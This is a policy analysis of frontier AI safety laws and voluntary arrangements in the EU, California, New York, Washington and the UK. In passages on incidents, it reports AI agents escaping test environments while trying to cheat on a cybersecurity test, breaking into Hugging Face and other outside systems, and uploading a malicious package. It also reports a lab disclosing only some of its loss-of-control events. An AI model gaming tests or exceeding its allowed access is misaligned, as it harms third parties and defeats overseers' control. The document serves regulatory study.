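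Companies have also begun to separate their voluntary promises from their legal duties. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 for its legal obligations and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI (2026) published a similar Frontier Governance Framework in May, stating that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. This separation lets a company experiment with stricter safeguards without making each one a legal duty, and withdraw them later without breaking the law.

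Making a company's safety framework legally binding can weaken the framework. A company that faces a penalty for breaking its commitments has a reason to promise less, or to write "may" instead of "will", unless the law also sets a minimum for what the framework must contain. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but they regard this as part of the accountability that frameworks should provide.

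## Laws that made frontier safety frameworks mandatory

The European Union, California and New York have each passed laws requiring practices that frontier AI companies began voluntarily. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will require the same from 1 January 2027. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. None of these laws limits how dangerous a model may be. They are a middle stage between voluntary standards and ordinary regulation, because companies are legally bound to follow safety rules but write most of those rules themselves.

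### The EU's duties and the Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are separate from the high-risk duties that legislators postponed. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. If the model has systemic risk, meaning it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm, Article 55 also requires the provider to test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission expects providers of these models to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing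 AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The Act does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies some of this detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A company that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to write a safety framework, define its own risk tiers, justify the level of risk it accepts, and report to the Commission's AI Office on each model.

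Signing the Code is optional. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that do not sign must show compliance another way. The Code does not create a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign any of it, but has the same legal duties as the others.

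The Commission could also have imposed common rules of its own if the experts had not finished the Code by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office had found it inadequate. It judged the Code adequate the day before that deadline and did not use this power. The power worked somewhat like a long-stop date, because companies that blocked a workable Code would have risked rules they had less influence over.

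### A year of duties without penalties

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine providers until 2 August 2026. Austria later proposed a similar grace period for high-risk systems, but the proposal failed. A grace period suited general-purpose models better because the Code was ready before the duties began, so companies could see what the Commission would accept.

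Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the Commission's approach during that year as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers, so this is an industry view. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that when the AI Office gained its powers, it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks about compliance. Not all of them were necessarily in breach, because the Act as passed gives models released before August 2025 another two years to comply. Still, dozens of companies had not published even this basic document under a duty that was binding but carried no penalties.

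Other requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, although Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The Commission can also restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*) and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

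Mätzler and Mondaq describe enforcement that had gone no further than requests for information. SaferAI had joined other groups in urging the Commission to use its powers early, and its Chloé Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. The Commission also has a political reason for caution. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences.

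*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The break-in happened shortly before the new powers took effect.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) followed a failed attempt at a stricter law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill on frontier models, and set up an expert working group (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). He objected that SB 1047 applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model would be used in high-risk settings. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

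In the text of SB 53, California's legislators found that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). California therefore treated a widespread voluntary practice as a reason to legislate, whereas the Consumer Product Safety Commission treats substantial compliance with an adequate voluntary standard as a reason not to regulate.

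SB 53 sets two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents and make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They also may not punish employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers or violations. Only large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also have a safety framework.

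The law defines catastrophic risk more precisely than most companies do. It covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or murder, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

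A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects:

- use of national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices
- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- measures to reduce catastrophic risk
- review of those measures before release or extensive internal use
- use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards
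- updates to the framework
- security of unreleased model weights
- response to critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the company's own use of its models

The duty on standards is weak. A company must describe its approach to incorporating them, but the law does not require any particular standard or define "industry-consensus best practices". METR's list of common elements might count, even though no open standards committee approved it. This wording lets companies add new standards to their frameworks without an amendment to the law, but a company could probably also comply by explaining why it had adopted very few.

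Companies can change their frameworks at any time. They must review them at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, much as SaferAI's researchers had recommended. The law sets no standard for the quality of the justification, and no state agency has to approve the change.

Under California's law, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue would risk up to 0.01% of that revenue for one violation under California's law and up to 3% under the EU's.

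The law also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who must have a framework. By 1 January 2027, and every year afterward, the department must recommend whether to update them. It must consider international standards, whether companies can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The reviews should help keep the law aimed at the most capable models as training methods change. But the department can only advise the legislature, and its review does not cover what a framework must contain.

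### Incidents that companies need not report

California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymized information.

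The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights, other unauthorized access to them, and loss of control of a model count only if someone dies or is injured. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which seems to require a disaster on the scale the law defines. The remaining category applies even without harm, if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to provoke that behavior, and thereby demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

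The Hugging Face break-in may therefore have fallen outside the definition, although it was the most prominent loss of control of the year. Nobody reported deaths or injuries, and the models were taking a test of hacking skills, so whether the incident qualifies depends on whether they also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. Under SB 53, developers can choose whether to disclose most near misses.

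A month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development, and monitoring during training and evaluation for events such as models breaking into computer systems. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, warned that the proposed duties could form a "moat" around established companies because smaller rivals would find them harder to afford. OpenAI itself argued in 2025 that early-stage companies often can't absorb such costs. SB 53 reduces this problem by exempting companies with less revenue from its main duties, and a monitoring rule could include the same exemption.

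### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act differed more from California's law before it was amended. The version that legislators passed in 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the changes replaced much of the text with California's and adopted its definition of covered models, but kept several of New York's own provisions. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the technology industry had pressed for a weaker law.

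The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it has two tiers and a revenue threshold of $500 million. The law firm Davis Polk notes that large frontier developers must implement, publish and follow safety frameworks. A first violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

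New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an AI-written news report, while California allows 15 days in most cases. According to Hochul's approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer may explain in its report what it does not know if an unaffiliated third party has modified the model.

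A more important difference is that New York will have a dedicated regulator. The law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services with authority to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's Office of Emergency Services mainly receives reports and can make rules only on narrow matters, such as which federal reporting requirements can substitute for the state's. New York might therefore be able to make its requirements more specific without a new law, but it may not do so. British ministers have not yet used a similar power over connected devices.

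### What the laws fix and what they leave open

| | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training computation | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for a framework | None | $500 million | $500 million |
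| Who sets capability thresholds and safeguards | The company, subject to review by the AI Office | The company | The company, though a state office can make rules |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

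All three laws specify which companies have duties, which broad risks they must consider and whom they must tell about incidents. None sets the test score at which a model counts as dangerous or the level of security its weights then require. In California, two companies could release equally capable models with very different safeguards, and both would comply if they had followed their own frameworks.

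The EU's system is the closest to the FAA's for small aircraft. A company can choose its own method, and the Commission can reject an inadequate one. Unlike the FAA, though, the Commission does not have to approve the method before a model goes on sale. California's Attorney General can sue a company for breaking its framework but cannot reject the framework because its thresholds are too high. A company therefore gains more from vague wording in California than in the EU.

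### The first alleged breach of SB 53

The first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of omitting safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

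OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said this model lacked such autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report it published with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgment. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have fixed any ambiguity before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

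Federal staff reviewed the American grid standards for ambiguity before they became enforceable. California made AI companies' frameworks enforceable without such a review, and each company interprets its own framework unless a court decides otherwise.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework for its legal duties, which reduces the chance of a similar dispute. If a court accepts that the Preparedness Framework goes beyond what the law requires, OpenAI could break a promise in that document without violating SB 53, although a misleading statement about its safety practices might still be illegal.

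### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California took a different legal route after the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His office argued that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because the company ran the models in a flawed testing environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

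An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The choice of older laws points to a limit of SB 53. Under that law, the state can seek a civil penalty for a violation, but Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He might still be able to use a breach of SB 53 to support his claim under the Unfair Competition Law, since that law covers unlawful practices.

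According to the complaint, OpenAI also told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, International Business Times UK reports in *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Not all of these were successful attacks, and many may have been minor. But if the figures are right, the public knew about at most a third of them until the state investigated. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of the others.

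### Waiting for auditors

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2030. The draft based this date on the readiness of auditors, to give what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The final law dropped the audit requirement and only requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties.

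California has since begun to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may check whether an AI company's internal controls comply with California law. They may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would compromise their independence. Auditors can also apply for a higher, state-approved status. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, companies still do not have to hire either kind of auditor, though an audit may help reduce their liability for harm. Days later, Newsom issued an order that moved some deadlines forward by about a year and set up an expert group to recommend how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws.

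*California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both laws because national and international AI standards were still developing. The group feared that California would add another, different set of requirements. This concern is reasonable because, although auditors can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised and applied the safeguards it described, it is harder to judge whether those tests and safeguards were good enough without a shared standard.

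Illinois went further in 2026 and became the first state to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California expects an audit requirement to become practical once there are enough credible auditors, while Illinois expects the requirement itself to produce them, much as the FAA expected rules to prompt standards for spaceflight.

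### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Opponents of state AI laws have sought pre-emption since 2025, arguing that 50 different sets of rules would be expensive to follow. In July 2025, however, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

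President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and denied certain broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. In April 2026 the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*). Colorado replaced that law with a weaker one before a court could rule. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House called a Utah bill similar to SB 53 "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate.

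None of this repealed a state law on frontier AI. An executive order can't repeal one by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the administration's main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year did not involve a statute. The attempts still had an effect, because a state may weaken or drop a bill to avoid conflict with the federal government.

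Congress is now considering a narrower approach. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed a three-year freeze on state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Depending on how courts read "new", California might keep its existing law but lose the power to strengthen it.

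After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed to replace this with a federal floor that would let states keep more protective laws and override only weaker ones. The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

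A floor solves only part of the industry's problem, since companies could still face stricter rules in some states than in others. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one national approach and argues that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objects to even a temporary freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The cost argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general, because New York copied much of California's text and both laws apply their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

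### Whether these laws lock in weak practice

Critics argue that such laws give official approval to whatever companies already do. Company frameworks scored poorly in SaferAI's study, and SB 53 does not require a company to improve its score. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said the law sets a low "floor" because a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, provided it follows the plan and is honest about it. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, objects more broadly that developers still largely decide how to evaluate models, which thresholds justify release and what outsiders learn. Once a law exists, legislators may also feel that they have dealt with the problem.

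Supporters reply that companies must now show their practices and keep to them. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said SB 53 provides "real accountability" (Jacobs, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*). The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports this up to a point. Under SB 53, the Midas Project could allege that OpenAI had violated the law, not just broken a promise as it could have alleged before 2026, and OpenAI had to defend its reading of a specific clause. The law also prevents companies from quietly dropping their frameworks, as they could when frameworks were voluntary.

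The power grid is a precedent for making flawed rules binding and improving them later, but federal regulators could order improvements to the grid's rules. California has no comparable power over company frameworks. Its legislature would have to pass a new law each time it wanted to raise the minimum requirements, and a federal freeze on such laws could prevent that.

State legislators have sought further measures since passing the first laws. Within a year of SB 53 taking effect, California had passed its auditor laws and Illinois had required audits. In September 2026, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked frontier companies to negotiate a joint safety pact with independent verification, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

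## Frontier AI rules deferred in Washington and London

California, New York and the EU have passed laws on frontier AI, but the US federal government and the UK government still rely on companies' voluntary cooperation. Both governments have acknowledged that binding rules may come. The US federal government has set no conditions for introducing them, while the UK published its conditions in February 2024. UK ministers have since promised a bill and postponed it.

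### A confidential review before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, made it federal policy to work "collaboratively with the private sector" on AI security. Under the order, companies may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. The order explicitly rules out treating the scheme as mandatory or as licensing, and it gives companies significant influence over which models are covered.

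David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, had lobbied against the stricter drafts. He called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a release. He also expected the review to cover only new models with a large jump in hacking ability.

Officials and leading AI companies met at the White House in early August to settle how the scheme would work. The government kept the result confidential, which annoyed smaller AI companies (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While the rules stay secret, outsiders can't tell which models qualify for review or whether a review has ever changed a release. The scheme therefore provides no public evidence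 on whether voluntary cooperation is working.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face the month after the order had escaped from a testing environment and were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News. CNN called the break-in the most severe of several incidents that summer.

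Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four more incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models access to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal the behavior. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

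Some of the targeted organizations never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The public may learn of a break-in like these only if the AI company discloses it, whereas a plane crash or a blackout is obvious to everyone. An event is a poor trigger for regulation if the companies that would be regulated control the news of it. The June scheme would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model in testing, because the scheme's review comes shortly before release.

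By September, some of the pressure for oversight came from the companies themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and for external watchdogs within AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, supported the call for a slowdown, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the warnings irresponsible. *Marile companii AI pregătesc un nou sistem de control* (Ion, 2026) reported that Trump and other Republicans rejected measures that would slow the industry, citing competition with China.

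### A self-regulator modeled on finance

In July Hassabis had proposed a US-led standards body that would test the most advanced models before release. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that regulates American brokers. The industry would provide most of its funding, the government would oversee it, and independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would staff it. According to Ion, Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown if risks grew too large.

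Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began discussing a standards authority for frontier AI, and OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on the idea with the other two. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. CNN's sources said the talks would continue with or without the Trump administration.

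FINRA would be hard to copy without the government. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it and approves its rules. FINRA can fine members or expel them from the business. Three AI companies could set up a testing laboratory, but they could not make a fourth submit its models. The power grid's standards body could not force companies to comply either until Congress gave its rules legal force in 2005. Meta, the likely fourth company, was already opposed, since Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the plan.

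Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree on when to release products or how fast to develop them risk accusations of collusion. Ion suggests that the body may need legislation partly for this reason. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In July Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering an independent regulator like FINRA that would report to the SEC. Such a regulator could have addressed both problems.

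Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. Private talks among three companies lack the openness and balance that a voluntary consensus standard requires. Hassabis's proposed staffing would help, but a body that depends on a few large companies for funding could still find it hard to fail their models. Investigators of the 2003 blackout criticized the grid's standards body for a similar dependence.

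House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies had no consensus on what the standards should be, and that Congress was less qualified than they were to write them. He wanted them to meet immediately and work out standards with the government.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump instead signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The heads of Microsoft and AMD, Palantir executives, and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

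The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. The signers say they believe each company should have four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
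3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended"
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and to see that the company fixes any problems

The first layer includes making sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This closely matches the summer's break-ins and is the clearest sign in the text that they influenced the accord. It also extends the commitments to training, which the June scheme did not cover.

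The accord acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law eventually, in a sentence quoted by the National Law Review. That sentence sets no date or condition for doing so and doesn't say who would decide. The accord therefore has a possible second stage but no trigger for it, and under these terms a law would come no closer whether companies kept or broke their commitments.

### The December deadlines

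The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement giving the dates. The December statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Layer | Date agreed in December | Still undecided |
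|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Who judges whether the controls are good enough |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | How independent it must be of the staff who run the controls |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | The auditor's qualifications, methods and date for finishing |
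| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | What it must do if an auditor finds a serious problem |

These dates are useful because outsiders can check whether some of them are met, for example whether a company has an auditor on 31 December. But companies had only four weeks from the announcement to hire one, and the commitments remain voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

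The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so an auditor hired in December may have no agreed minimum to audit against until the end of January. The auditor could help the company write that minimum, but it would then be checking its own work, which California's new law bars registered AI auditors from doing starting in 2029.

The minimum standards are "internal", so each company can apparently write its own. Six companies could meet the January deadline with six different standards, which is roughly the situation they already have with their safety frameworks. The signers promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but the accord sets no date for a common standard. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), citing the American news outlet Semafor, reported that the companies and the government had not fully defined the "critical areas" the controls must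 monitor.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due 120 days after its creation on 4 October, around 1 February, which is a day after the January deadlines. If the task force delayed the report by a few weeks, it could use the results of those deadlines in its advice. But the companies have not promised to publish their auditors' findings, so the task force would have to ask for them.

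### Can anyone enforce the accord?

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised its "self-policing". In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former member of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) judges the accord by the standard for CFIUS's own agreements. CFIUS can require companies to reduce national security risks from foreign investment, and its agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The former member says CFIUS lawyers would strike out the accord's main verbs, "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has broken a belief, and finds the firmer "will" only in the promise to meet regularly.

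That reading slightly understates the text. In the accord, the companies also say they "are committed to doing this", meaning the controls and audits, whether or not a law requires them. A public commitment can have legal consequences even if it is not made in a contract. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, might be able to act against a company that breaks its promises.

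An FTC deception case is a realistic possibility. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force, and his agency has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But a deception case needs a claim that someone can prove false, such as "we have hired an external auditor." Claims like "our controls are robust" are mostly too vague to disprove. The December commitments are therefore easier to enforce than the accord, although neither includes a penalty of its own.

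Cato's main argument for the accord is flexibility. Companies choose their controls and their auditors, so the government does not have to license auditors or prescribe technical measures that may soon be out of date. Auditors might find a faulty process before it causes harm. If something goes wrong, a court could use the audit record to distinguish recklessness from an honest accident. The National Law Review makes a similar case for basing future law on this structure, because a duty to have effective controls and independent tests should stay relevant longer than detailed rules about how to build a model.

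Critics object that the accord has no penalties, no qualifications for auditors, no required testing methods and no duty to publish results. The company being audited also chooses and pays the auditor. Public companies do the same with their financial auditors, but those auditors work under legal standards and a regulator inspects them. An AI auditor who wants to be hired again has fewer reasons to report problems.

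The auditor's task is narrow as well. Under the accord, it assesses whether controls operate "as intended", which doesn't settle whether those controls are adequate. A monitoring system designed to catch half of all attempted break-ins could pass if it caught half. The December statement describes the auditor's purpose more broadly, as monitoring "model safety", but without a safety standard, the company and its auditor will have to decide what that covers.

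AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary on the accord, overstates its case when it argues that the signers gave up almost nothing because every frontier company already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. In SaferAI's study of 12 safety frameworks, seven scored zero on internal audit, though companies may do more than they write down. An accord that made the weaker companies copy the stronger ones would have some value, even if it required little change from the stronger ones.

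Cato also criticizes the accord, mainly for leaving the government's role undefined. No agency has the job of deciding whether controls are robust, and a company can't know whether a good audit would protect it from legal action. Officials might punish a company through other means, such as export controls, with little need to justify themselves. A new company that never signed would have no duties under the accord, while courts could hold smaller companies to a standard they had no part in writing. A statute could solve these problems by specifying who must comply, who decides and what the penalties are.

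### The FRONTIER Act, Amodei's plan and regulatory capture

Besides limiting state laws, the FRONTIER Act would put much of the accord's structure into federal law. Crowell & Moring lists internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation among the principles they share. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so unless this one passes before 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

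Amodei proposed more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. The legislation he proposed would require frontier companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

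The power to block training would go well beyond the accord and the state laws. Under the accord, an auditor who finds a serious fault reports to the company's board, and under California's law the state can seek a fine. Under Amodei's plan, the government could intervene before the company creates a dangerous model. The summer's incidents support focusing on what happens inside the laboratory, because the Hugging Face break-in took place before any release.

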